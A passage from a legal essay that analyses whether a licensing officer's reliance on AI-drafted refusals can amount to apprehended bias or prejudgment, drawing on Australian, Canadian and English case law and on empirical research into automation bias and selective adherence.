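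Jagot and Beech-Jones contrasted *SunshineLoans* with cases in which a judge's earlier findings were not binding at the later hearing. In one of these, *British American Tobacco v Laurie* (2011), a judge had found, on a preliminary application in an unrelated case, that a tobacco company had adopted its document-retention policy for fraudulent purposes. He acknowledged that the evidence might be different at a later trial, but the High Court still disqualified him from hearing a claim by a smoker's widow, which raised the same issue. In *R v Watson* (1976), the High Court also disqualified a judge who had said during preliminary applications that he would not accept either party's evidence at trial without corroboration.

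An AI draft has the same weakness as the findings in *Laurie*, because it reaches a conclusion on an open question before all the material is in. But the judge in *Laurie* was himself persuaded of the fraud, and the judge in *Watson* was describing his own view of the parties. A draft waiting in a queue does not show that anyone has been persuaded. The applicant needs evidence that the officer accepted the draft's conclusion before considering the answer. An approval logged before the answer arrived would be good evidence of this, as would a message to a colleague.

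### Human decision-makers who made up their minds early

Judges often begin writing before a hearing, and a working draft does not by itself prove a closed mind. A judge may even change a judgment after delivering it. In *Re L and B* (2013), a family judge found that a father had injured his child, then decided two months later that she could not say which parent was responsible. The UK Supreme Court held that she was entitled to change her mind because the court had not yet sealed the order.

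Parties rarely see a judge's unfinished draft, so the rulings on early conclusions mostly concern what judges have said aloud. The closest case to a refusal drafted before argument is *Antoun v The Queen* (2006), decided by the High Court of Australia. In a criminal trial without a jury, defence counsel wanted to argue that the prosecution had not produced enough evidence for there to be a case to answer. As soon as counsel mentioned this argument, the judge said he would reject it. He later let counsel make the argument, then rejected it for the reasons he had already given. The High Court found that the judge appeared to have prejudged the argument, even though he had good grounds for thinking it weak, and that letting counsel speak afterwards did not cure the problem.

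The English Court of Appeal has decided cases on similar points. In *Steadman-Byrne v Amjad* (2007), the judge called counsel into his room after hearing the claimants but before hearing the defence witnesses, and made clear that he believed the claimants. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because he appeared to have reached a firm view about who was telling the truth when only one side had given evidence. In *Southwark v Jiminez* (2003), by contrast, an employment tribunal expressed a strongly unfavourable view of an employer's conduct before the case had finished. The Court of Appeal found no bias because it regarded the view as provisional and considered that the employer could still try to change it.

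A written draft should be judged the same way. How strongly it is worded matters less than whether the decision-maker treated it as provisional and whether the losing side had a real chance to change the result. Disclosing a provisional view can make a hearing fairer. In *SunshineLoans*, Edelman said it would have been unfair for the judge to stay silent about his criticisms, since a party cannot answer a concern it does not know about.

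In *Bias by Hearing Conduct*, discussing a 2025 British Columbia appeal over a composting facility permit, Daly says that administrative decision-makers rarely conduct a hearing in a way that suggests they had made up their minds before it ended.

A person may also appear committed to a result without having written or said anything. In *Al-Hasan* (2005), a deputy prison governor had to rule on whether an order to search prisoners was lawful. He had been in the room when the governor approved the order but, as Oxford University Press notes, had played no part in making it. The House of Lords found an appearance of bias. The same objection would apply to a licensing officer who sat through a meeting where managers approved a batch of AI-generated refusals, and who then had to consider the applicants' answers.

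### Three ways of using the early refusal

Suppose the office sends the draft refusal to the applicant and asks for comments. British regulators often do something similar. The Competition and Markets Authority, for example, publishes provisional findings in its market investigations and invites responses before it decides. Sending the draft also helps to satisfy the hearing rule, because the applicant can see which complaints matter most and correct mistakes. If the covering letter explains that nobody has made a decision yet, and an officer does consider the comments, an allegation of prejudgment will probably fail. The letter would not help the authority if the invitation was a formality, for example because the officer had already told a colleague to remove the applicant from the register of licence holders. The comments would then be as pointless as the argument that counsel eventually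 made in *Antoun*.

A draft is harder to judge if it sits in the queue until the reply comes and then goes out unchanged. The officer may have read the reply carefully and found nothing that affected the reasons. But reasons written before the reply cannot deal with anything new in it. Suppose the applicant had pointed out that two of the complaints were about another business with a similar name, and the refusal still relied on both. The observer might then reasonably fear that the officer was not open to persuasion. If the reply merely repeated an explanation already on file, the unchanged text would be very little evidence of prejudgment.

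In either case it would probably be simpler to complain that the officer failed to consider the reply. The officer can best protect the authority by writing a few sentences answering the reply before issuing the refusal.

Suppose that, before reading the reply, the officer writes to a colleague that "the system has refused it". These are the officer's own words, and they suggest that the matter is closed. The authority might rely on *Condron v National Assembly for Wales* (2006), a case about an opencast coal mine. The day before a planning committee met, its chairman told an objector that he was "going to go with the Inspector's report". The Court of Appeal found no apparent bias, accepting that he could have been inclined to follow the report and still have been willing to listen at the meeting.

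*Condron* would help the authority only a little. The inspector had heard the objectors at a public inquiry before writing the report, whereas the AI system produced its refusal without the applicant's reply. The chairman was also talking about how he expected to vote, so he plainly knew he still had a choice to make. The officer's message implies that the system has already made the choice. It would be less damaging if the officer had sent it after weighing the reply, perhaps as careless shorthand for the status on the screen. If the officer sent it before then, it supports a complaint of unlawful delegation even better than one of prejudgment, because the officer seems to have thought there was nothing left to decide.

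## When bias in a helper or in the file reaches the decision-maker

A licensing officer who has no stake in a case and no fixed view of it may still rely on someone who has one or the other. Courts faced this problem long before AI, in disputes about junior officials, panel members and civil servants who prepared papers for a minister. They have also dealt with files containing damaging material irrelevant to the decision. Both kinds of case matter here because a lawyer can describe an AI draft either as advice from a helper or as a document in the file.

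### Partial helpers

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999) concerned a biased subordinate. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman, had worked illegally in Canada for eleven years as a live-in domestic and had four children there. She asked immigration officials to let her apply for permanent residence without leaving the country. A junior officer, Lorenz, reviewed her file and recommended refusal, and a senior officer, Caden, refused the request. In the file notes, Lorenz dwelt on her mental illness, her domestic work and the number of her children, and predicted that she would burden the welfare system, probably for the rest of her life.

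The government argued that the notes did not matter because Caden had made the decision. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the duty to be impartial covers every immigration officer who plays "a significant role" in a decision, including one who only reviews the file for a superior. It also treated Lorenz's notes as the reasons for the refusal, since officials had supplied them when Baker's lawyer asked for reasons. Apparent bias in the reasons tainted the decision itself, so Baker did not have to show that Caden shared Lorenz's attitudes. The court set the refusal aside for apprehended bias, and because it gave unreasonably little weight to the children's interests.

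A helper can also lack impartiality because of earlier work on the case. In the High Court of Australia's *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), a Staffordshire terrier had injured a woman who was trying to stop an attack on another dog. Kirsten Hughes, a council officer, decided on the charges against the terrier's owner, Tania Isbester, and instructed the solicitors who negotiated her guilty plea. The council then had to choose between destroying the terrier and a lesser measure, such as restrictions on how Isbester kept it.

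Hughes set up a panel of three officials, including herself, to consider this. She gave the other two the prosecution's evidence and her own notes of the court hearing. She later agreed she had played a major role in the panel's discussion. A more senior member, Angelo Kourambas, chose destruction, and Hughes drafted the reasons for him to sign.

All five judges found apprehended bias and quashed the order. Hughes had nothing to gain financially, and the court did not suggest that she had acted improperly. But a prosecutor may want the outcome to vindicate their own view of the case, and the judges thought it unrealistic that this interest ended with the guilty plea. The council's argument that Kourambas alone had made the decision failed, because Hughes had played a material part in making it and might have influenced him.

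Justice Gageler, who agreed with the result, explained how to apply the test for apprehended bias to a helper. The party must show how the suspect factor might affect the helper, and then how the helper might affect the final decision. Neither step requires proof of what anybody actually thought. He illustrated this with *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), in which a magistrates' clerk belonged to a firm of solicitors that was acting against the accused driver in a claim over the same collision. The clerk withdrew with the magistrates to consider the case. They did not consult him and he said nothing about it, but the conviction was still quashed.

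In *Hot Holdings Pty Ltd v Creasy* (2002), the High Court of Australia held that a helper's financial interest did not invalidate a minister's decision. Several applicants wanted to explore the same land in Western Australia. A mining warden held a ballot, which Hot Holdings won, and recommended that the Minister for Mines grant it the licence. Two civil servants, Phillips and Burton, agreed that their department should support the recommendation, and asked a colleague, Miasi, to draft the advice. Miasi owned 40,000 shares in a company that had an option to buy 80% of the licence if Hot Holdings got it. Phillips's adult son also owned shares in that company. The minister, who did not know about either shareholding, considered the advice for six weeks, met Burton and a government lawyer, and granted the licence.

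A state court set the licence aside because an official with a financial interest had taken part in the advice, "albeit at the periphery". The High Court of Australia restored the licence. Miasi had sat in on his colleagues' discussion without influencing it, and had then only put their conclusion into words. Chief Justice Gleeson thought an interested person's actual role must matter, and contrasted a typist who owned shares with a head of department on whose advice the minister acted. The shares owned by Phillips's son did not count, since they would not have disqualified Phillips even if Phillips had been the decision-maker.

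Justices Gaudron, Gummow and Hayne objected to calling a decision itself biased, because bias is a characteristic of people. People who supply information to a decision-maker often have an interest in the result, and the justices thought it would be wrong to treat every decision that relies on such people as unlawful. They left open what would happen if an interested official had played a larger part, for example by slanting a briefing paper.

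### How much the helper contributed

Hughes and Miasi both drafted a document for someone else to sign, and both were in the room while others discussed the outcome. But Hughes took part in the discussion that led directly to the decision, whereas Miasi wrote up an instruction that was already settled, and others changed his draft considerably before the head of the department signed it. Lorenz, unlike Miasi, had weighed the file and chosen what to recommend. The helper's influence over the result made the difference. Courts are stricter about an opponent of the affected person, whose mere presence at the final deliberations may be enough, as it was in *Sussex Justices*.

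By this measure, an AI system that generates a recommended refusal with reasons does the same job as Lorenz, while one that tidies the wording of a decision the officer has already reached does the same job as Miasi. An AI summary could fall into either category, depending on whether the officer reads anything else.

It also matters whether the decision-maker considered the matter independently. In *Hot Holdings*, the judges proceeded on the basis that the minister had done so, because an allegation that he had merely rubber-stamped the advice had failed in the lower courts. A licensing authority would find it harder to rely on the case if its officer had approved forty drafts in a morning.

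Daly's *Prior Involvement and the Law of Bias* explains the law of bias by how close the earlier involvement was to the decision in time and space. This fits *Isbester* well, since the council scheduled the panel hearing for less than three weeks after the guilty plea. The explanation is harder to apply to AI, because the people who built the system may have finished their work a year earlier in another country, but its output reaches the officer moments before the decision.

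Outside consultants can influence a decision as much as staff do. In *Orange v Director of Telecommunications Regulation (No 2)* (2000), an Irish regulator had used consultants to help it compare bids for a mobile phone licence, and Orange, a losing bidder, alleged bias. The Irish Supreme Court let the award stand. It would not infer bias merely from mistakes in the evaluation, so Orange needed evidence of partiality from outside the decision itself. An applicant who shows only that an AI draft contained errors would face the same obstacle, even if the draft was central to the decision. Evidence about who configured the system, or who gained from its recommendations, would be more useful.

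### Prejudicial material in the file

The High Court of Australia's *CNY17 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) was about a bundle of documents sent to a decision-maker. A Faili Kurdish man had asked for protection in Australia, saying that he would be in danger in Iraq, and an immigration official refused. The Immigration Assessment Authority then had to review the refusal, normally by reading the documents without interviewing him. By statute, the Secretary, who headed the immigration department, had to send the Authority any material he considered relevant, and the Authority had to consider whatever he sent.

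The department's bundle included 48 pages that had no bearing on whether the man needed protection. They referred to a "riot" at his detention centre, a history of "aggressive and/or challenging behaviour" and an interview with a national security team. Nobody showed him these pages, and he learned what was in the bundle only after he went to court. The Authority upheld the refusal. It wrote that it had considered the Secretary's material but did not mention the 48 pages.

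The judges found apprehended bias by three to two. Justices Nettle and Gordon relied on a combination of facts: the Secretary had put the pages forward as relevant, the Authority had to consider them, they were prejudicial, and the man could not see them. The minister pointed out that officials routinely set irrelevant documents aside, but Nettle and Gordon thought this would not remove the risk of a subconscious effect. They thought the Authority could have invited the man to comment, if that was the best way to avoid an appearance of bias.

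Justice Edelman agreed that there was apprehended bias and put more weight on what the Authority had written. It had told the man that it would decide on the basis of the department's information, and its reasons contained a "deafening silence" about the 48 pages. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gageler, dissenting, inferred instead from that silence that the reviewer had recognised the pages as irrelevant and discarded them. In their view, the pages added only "dashes of colour" because the man had already disclosed a conviction for breaking a window and charges over the disturbance. They thought the pages were not shocking enough to stay on a reviewer's mind, unlike the charge of serious sexual assault in *AMA16*, a 2017 case in which a lower court had found apprehended bias.

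*Silence and Bias* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020) says the split illustrates how difficult the rule against bias can be to apply. Nettle and Gordon thought that the complaint did not depend on anything the Authority did when it decided or afterwards, while the other three judges were willing to take its reasons into account. This disagreement matters especially for AI drafts because, if Nettle and Gordon are right, an officer who has seen prejudicial material in an AI draft cannot repair the damage simply by writing careful reasons later.

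Kiefel and Gageler would have been much more worried if the pages had contained the Secretary's own opinion of the man's character or claim. The reviewer ranked far below the Secretary, so an observer would hesitate to rule out that such an opinion had influenced the result.

### Four problems with an AI system

Suppose an audit finds that the licensing system recommends refusal too often for applicants from the east of the town. This disparity appears only across many cases and may not have affected a particular draft, whereas Lorenz's notes revealed prejudice about Baker herself. An applicant's case would be much closer to *Baker* if the draft described people from the east side as unreliable, and closer still if the officer sent out that text as the reasons for the decision.

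It also matters who knew about the disparity. Skewed output does not by itself make an unsuspecting officer partial. But if managers had read the audit and told officers to keep relying on the drafts, the observer might well fear that the applicant's address would affect the result. In *Addressing Disconnection*, an article about automated decisions in Australia, Huggins thinks *actual* bias would probably require strong evidence that the officer knew certain outputs were biased and still relied on them unduly. She considers this improbable in practice. Apprehended bias requires less, but a claim under equality law would often be simpler if the disparity followed race or another protected characteristic.

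A second authority's system might mark an applicant "high risk" because of a noise complaint at a house where they once lived. (Risk indicators also featured in *Mehrara*, a Canadian visa case.) If the office manual requires officers to consider the flag and the applicant cannot see it, the facts resemble those of *CNY17*. In some ways the applicant's argument for apprehended bias is stronger than it was in that case. The reviewer there could read the 48 pages and see that they were irrelevant, but an officer who sees only the words "high risk" cannot tell that the flag rests on an old noise complaint. The flag is also an assessment of the applicant by the officer's own employer, so it is closer to the kind of opinion that would have worried the dissenting judges.

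The authority could reply that a two-word label is much less damaging than 48 pages about riots and security interviews. Nettle and Gordon accepted that some prejudicial material would be too mild to create apprehended bias. A "medium risk" flag is probably that mild. For a more serious flag, the authority should tell the applicant what the flag is based on and invite comments before the officer decides. Removing the noise complaint from the data would be better still.

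*Isbester* becomes relevant if an authority uses one system for both enforcement and licensing. Investigators might use it to choose businesses to inspect and to organise the complaints, and a licensing panel might later ask it for a draft decision. The software has no desire to be proved right, so it is not an accuser in the way that Hughes was. If the investigators and the panel only use the same general-purpose chatbot in separate accounts, that is hardly more objectionable than sharing a word processor.

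The objection is much stronger if the system carries the investigators' views to the panel. Investigators who write the instructions for the panel's drafts influence the decision much as Hughes did, even if they never attend a meeting. The system might also store their private notes and use them in the draft, which would give the panel one side's material without the applicant's answer. In *Isbester*, Gageler quoted a 1941 report on American agencies, which similarly warned that investigators who joined in a decision would be likely to introduce facts they had discovered privately and that nobody had tested at the hearing. An authority could meet most of this objection by keeping the investigators' instructions and stored material separate from the panel's.

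The company that supplies the system may have an interest in the outcome, for example if it also sells a training course that refused applicants must take before they reapply. A fixed fee for each case would not create such an interest, because the company would earn the same whatever the result. If the company decided how the system weighs complaints, it has influenced the recommendation in every case, which is a far greater influence than Miasi had in a single case.

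The authority can still argue from *Hot Holdings* that people with an interest in the result may lawfully supply information. But an officer knows to treat a letter from the applicant's competitor with caution, and may assume that the AI draft is neutral. The Australian judges did not decide whether a slanted briefing from an interested person would be enough to taint the decision, so the applicant would rely on *Baker* to argue that partiality in a central helper can do so. Proof that the company could adjust how readily the system recommended refusal would help the applicant. If the company had deliberately skewed the system, the applicant might do better to allege fraud than bias. Gaudron, Gummow and Hayne noted that fraud in this context has a broad meaning that includes acting for an improper purpose.

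### Can software be biased in law?

Software has no mind in the ordinary sense that could be closed or partial. Huggins sees this as a serious obstacle to applying the bias rule when nobody meaningfully reviews an automated output. She links this to *Pintarich* (2018), in which the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter did not contain a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion. Huggins also doubts that the fair-minded observer would know enough about a complex system to recognise bias in its data or code.

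Where a human officer makes the decision, Huggins relies on *Hot Holdings* to argue that programmers are probably too distant from the officer for their actions or interests to affect the officer's impartiality. The comparison is not convincing. Miasi's role was peripheral because he did not influence what the advice recommended, but a programmer far from the officer can still greatly influence what the system recommends.

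Lim's *Re-thinking Bias in the Age of Automation* considers decisions made wholly by automated systems. It describes how bias can enter the output of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, but expects courts to struggle to apply the bias rule to them. Other lawyers have been more willing to use the language of bias. Justice Melissa Perry of Australia's Federal Court, whose article Huggins discusses, has suggested that using a pre-programmed process for a discretionary decision without human oversight could raise questions of prejudgment or bias. Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019), which concerns English law, cites the cases on apparent bias alongside research on biased computer systems, and notes that bias involving a protected characteristic could also be unlawful discrimination.

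When a person makes the final decision, *CNY17* offers a way around much of this dispute. The 48 pages had no state of mind either, and the judges asked what effect the pages might have on the person who read them. A court could ask the same about an AI draft without deciding whether the system was partial. This argument is strongest if the draft contains something both damaging and irrelevant, such as the noise complaint. It is weaker if the model gives too much weight to complaints that the officer must consider anyway. It does not apply to a fully automated decision, because there is no human reader to influence.

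### Relevance and unreasonableness

Lim prefers two other grounds of judicial review, relevance and unreasonableness, because she thinks judges could adapt them more easily to automated decisions. Under the relevance ground, a decision-maker must consider the matters the statute makes relevant and ignore those it makes irrelevant. In *Hot Holdings*, Gleeson recognised that partial advice may sometimes lead a decision-maker to take an irrelevant matter into account. The applicant with the noise complaint could therefore argue that the officer had relied on something outside the licensing statute, without having to say whether anyone or anything was biased.

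Unreasonableness covers, among other things, a decision that lacks "an evident and intelligible justification". Huggins considers this ground potentially more useful than the bias rule. In *Austral Fisheries* (1993), an Australian court found a decision unreasonable because the rules behind it contained a statistical fallacy. In *Amato* (2019), a Robodebt case, the court's order described a debt decision based solely on income averaging as irrational. A licensing system that recommended refusal because of a meaningless correlation could face a similar challenge. But Huggins warns that unreasonableness is hard to establish and that courts treat it as a last resort.

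Reliance on an irrelevant matter can also be harder to prove than apprehended bias. An applicant must usually show that the officer actually relied on the matter, and a short refusal letter may not mention it. In *CNY17*, Kiefel and Gageler explained that such silence ordinarily suggests the decision-maker did not intentionally rely on the material. The authority may also argue that the mistake could not realistically have changed the result. A bias complaint avoids these difficulties, so it may be sensible to plead both grounds when a prejudicial flag was on the officer's screen.

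The choice of ground may affect other applicants too. After a finding of bias, a different person normally decides the case again, but Huggins notes that no follow-up mechanism ensures that the agency will correct its system. A ruling that the licensing statute makes an old noise complaint irrelevant would help other applicants more, because the authority could not lawfully rely on such complaints in their cases either.

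## Whether the pull of a machine's draft is itself apprehended bias

An AI draft may contain nothing damaging or irrelevant and come from a system that treats all groups alike, built by a company that gains nothing from refusals. The applicant's lawyer can still object that the officer read the draft before deciding. The argument for apprehended bias would run as follows:

1. People who see a recommendation before they decide tend to follow it.
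2. A fair-minded observer would know this.
3. The observer might therefore fear that the officer did not decide the case on its merits.
4. Reliance on a draft can therefore amount to apprehended bias.

### Do people follow the recommendation they see?

Researchers first identified automation bias in aircraft crews. Mosier and Skitka, who defined it in 1996, described two kinds of mistake it causes: omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers and called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect" across research fields. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, summarise this work for public lawyers and point out that until recently none of it concerned public administration.

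Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then ran three studies in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. The participants acted as school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts, a task much like the licensing officer's. They read a written evaluation of each teacher and saw a numerical prediction of how well the teacher would perform. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a person had.

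Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the human expert in any of the three studies. Those in the third study, who were civil servants, followed it less readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attributed this to a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that flagged benefit claimants partly by nationality. The studies compared two sources of advice, so they do not show how strongly either one influenced people.

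Experiments have found that AI suggestions strongly influence doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

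| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had invented the AI product, so the figures do not show how often a real one would mislead radiologists.

The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested language-model advice on doctors who had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those whose advice contained errors scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap is between good advice and bad advice, so some of it may reflect the help that good advice gives. A simulated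 study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, included a baseline, and accuracy fell significantly below it when the AI's advice was wrong.

A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is more reassuring. Researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. They could barely tell the two sets apart, and concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted the model's assessments. However, similar notes do not show what a doctor would do with a wrong recommendation.

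*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests why studies of automation bias get different results. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it, while the four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. A licensing authority could rely on this, since its officers know their work. But an officer clearing a backlog may be under much the same pressure to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

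### What judges do with recommendations

The best evidence against the lawyer's first claim comes from American criminal courts, where judges have used risk scores for years. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026) reviews the first randomised field trial of such a score, with a sample of 1,891. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

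The 70% figure is weak evidence either way, because the judges would presumably have made many of the same decisions without the recommendation. Other studies in the review also found that judges often override these tools, and one found that the tools' influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

They also warn that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States. Most of those tools use old statistical formulas. A bail score leaves the judge to find the facts and explain the result, whereas a language model can write findings and reasons that are ready to sign.

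In the largest experiment with judges and a language model, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan were randomly assigned to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second received JudgeGPT and only general technology training, and the third received only the general training. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing, and the JudgeGPT training steered them towards improving and summarising text instead of generating whole documents.

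These results suggest that judges can use a language model heavily without an obvious loss of quality. They do not show whether a judge who receives a proposed *outcome* is likely to adopt it, which the licensing applicant needs to know.

The lawyer's first claim is therefore true only in a limited form. Wrong recommendations can mislead professionals, sometimes badly, but nobody has shown that judges or officials generally defer to them. Kazim and Tomlinson list trust in the system, mental workload, the seriousness of a mistake and existing stereotypes as factors that affect automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

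### Selective adherence

In one of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies, the teacher with the lowest prediction had a traditionally Moroccan name for some participants, while others saw only traditionally Dutch names. Participants were significantly more likely to follow the low prediction when the teacher had the Moroccan name. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to defer to advice when it matches a stereotype one holds *selective adherence*.

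Kazim and Tomlinson cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which found that judges were more likely to override the algorithm in favour of harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Part of the difference arose because judges in counties with larger white populations were more receptive to the tool, but individual judges also treated similar defendants differently. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. That result concerns professional judgement, not ethnic stereotypes, but it also shows people using a machine's advice to confirm what they already think.

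Selective adherence gives the applicant a much stronger bias complaint than automation bias does. An officer who checks draft refusals carefully for most applicants but quickly approves those for people from the east of the town is treating that group less fairly. The AI draft gives the officer a respectable reason for doing so. This is partiality in the ordinary legal sense, and would be even if a junior colleague had written the drafts.

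This kind of bias is hard to prove. Suppose the office's log shows that an officer rejected one draft refusal in five for applicants from the west side but only one in fifty for those from the east. The authority could answer, as in *ALA15*, that someone must first compare the files, since the drafts for the east side might have been better. If the files were similar, the log would be strong evidence of apprehended bias, and also of discrimination if the difference corresponded to the applicants' ethnicity.

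### Would the observer know about automation bias?

A court could readily accept that the observer, who understands human frailty, knows a ready-made answer is tempting. It is less clear that the observer knows anything about mammogram experiments. An applicant who puts such research in evidence must expect the authority to produce Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, and a well-informed observer would know that the findings are mixed.

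Actual members of the public seem untroubled by this kind of assistance. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought a decision by an algorithm alone was less fair than one by a human. This gap closed when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

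An authority could cite this study as evidence that a reasonable person would not object to the licensing officer. But Chen and colleagues warn that an institution can make a flawed system look legitimate by adding a nominal reviewer, because people respond to a human's presence and hardly notice how thoroughly that human checks. They call this "human-washing".

The study's finding should not decide the legal question, because the law's observer is informed. A person who knows that the officer spent only seconds on each file has a reason for concern that a casual survey respondent may overlook. But the study weakens any claim that the public already distrusts a human who works from an algorithm's recommendation. The applicant has to persuade the court that an informed observer would be more suspicious than the public.

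### Is an inattentive mind a partial one?

An observer who fears that the officer relied on the draft may fear carelessness rather than bias. An officer who approves whatever the system proposes would wrongly renew a licence as readily as wrongly refuse one. That officer has no preference for or against applicants, and the bias rule has never guaranteed a diligent decision-maker.

The applicant can reply that prejudgment does not require a preference either. The judge in *Antoun* had no stake in the trial but decided an argument before hearing it. The test in *Ebner* is whether something might lead the decision-maker away from the legal and factual merits, and a recommendation might do that without creating any sympathy or hostility. The officer's habit may be neutral across a year's work, but a draft *refusal* can sway the officer only against the applicant it concerns.

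This reply works for commission errors, where the officer adopts a wrong recommendation, but it does not work well for omission errors. If an AI summary leaves out the applicant's clean record and the officer never notices the omission, the officer may still be willing to be persuaded by that record. The complaint should then be that the officer failed to consider it.

A more serious difficulty is that *Jia Legeng* defines prejudgment as an unalterable commitment, and the experiments show a weaker pull than that. Some radiologists rated the mammogram correctly even when the suggestion was wrong, and American judges regularly override risk scores. A person who is influenced by a draft but can still reject it has a provisional view, which the law allows.

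The applicant could avoid this problem by complaining of improper influence instead of a closed mind, as in *CNY17*. But unlike the irrelevant pages in that case, an ordinary draft discusses the complaints the officer must consider, so a court would need some reason to regard its influence as improper. The best such reason would be that the system proposed a result before the applicant had answered, so the draft gave weight to only one side of the case.

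### Human drafts influence people too

If a draft's pull were enough for apprehended bias, much of ordinary government would be unlawful, because ministers have long read departmental advice before deciding. The High Court of Australia saw nothing wrong with the minute in White's case. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's results support this objection, since their participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the human.

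Experiments on jurors suggest the same thing. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, participants read about criminal cases in which a judge and an AI system made conflicting recommendations. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses the data and finds that mitigating circumstances changed the sentences participants chose, but whether a recommendation came from the judge or the AI made no significant difference.

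The applicant therefore has to show what the machine adds. One possibility is repetition, since an officer who has approved hundreds of sound drafts may come to trust them and stop checking. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to create that kind of trust. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher's commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept output routinely instead of scrutinising it carefully, and that they gradually become worse at spotting errors.

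The evidence on repetition is thin, however. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model that assumes, rather than measures, that a judge becomes more responsive to recommendations as a larger share of her cases carries one. The American study that found a declining influence over time suggests that experience can also make people more sceptical. A court would learn more about an authority's officers from the authority's own records than from either source.

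A faulty system can also do damage on a larger scale than a careless clerk, because it can make the same mistake in every office that uses it. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, an article on the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, Peluso Lopes (2025) relies partly on this capacity to magnify errors when she rejects the idea that human and artificial decision-making are equally problematic. Scale is a good reason for regulators to worry, but it has little bearing on whether one officer was impartial in one case. It matters indirectly, because only a machine could have supplied the officer with forty complete refusals in a morning, leaving a few minutes for each.

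The applicant has a better answer, which is that the model is opaque. The officer can ask a human colleague why they recommended refusal, and may know that the colleague is too harsh about noise complaints. A language model can also generate an explanation on request, but this may not reveal what led it to recommend refusal. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research by Lyell and Coiera which found that automation bias is more likely when a system's output is hard to verify. Fluent writing may increase this bias by sounding confident, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

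How much opacity matters depends on the type of output. An officer can compare draft reasons with the complaints and the applicant's answer without understanding the model. The officer can't check a bare risk score this way, so a court could more easily see why the officer might defer to it.

### Can training solve the problem?

Keeping an open mind is harder for an officer with an AI draft than for a judge who has read an inadmissible confession. The judge knows to ignore the confession, but the licensing authority gave the officer the draft *to use*, so the officer has to benefit from the draft's contents while resisting its conclusion. The authority may argue that professionals know how to keep an open mind, and courts do presume that judges are impartial and expect experienced decision-makers to put aside things they should not have seen. That expectation does not fit an AI draft well,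 because the officer was meant to see it.

Training and experience help only to some extent. Wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced radiologists, and errors in the advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained doctors. Under the European Union's AI Act, judges may become responsible for overseeing the high-risk systems that assist them. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines judges' skills, motivations and biases and concludes that this oversight is too much for them to do alone.

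These findings show that training does not make a person immune to the pull of a machine's draft, but they do not establish that an observer should distrust every trained person who reads one. A court may reasonably place more trust in a judge who must explain the result in public than in a junior officer working to a daily target.

### From a general tendency to one decision

The test for apprehended bias requires only a reasonable fear of bias, not proof of what happened in the officer's mind. This partly answers the objection that the psychological evidence describes people in general and not the particular officer. The applicant also does not have to show that the draft was wrong. Researchers plant wrong suggestions because that makes deference easy to detect, but an officer who blindly follows a correct draft has equally failed to consider the case.

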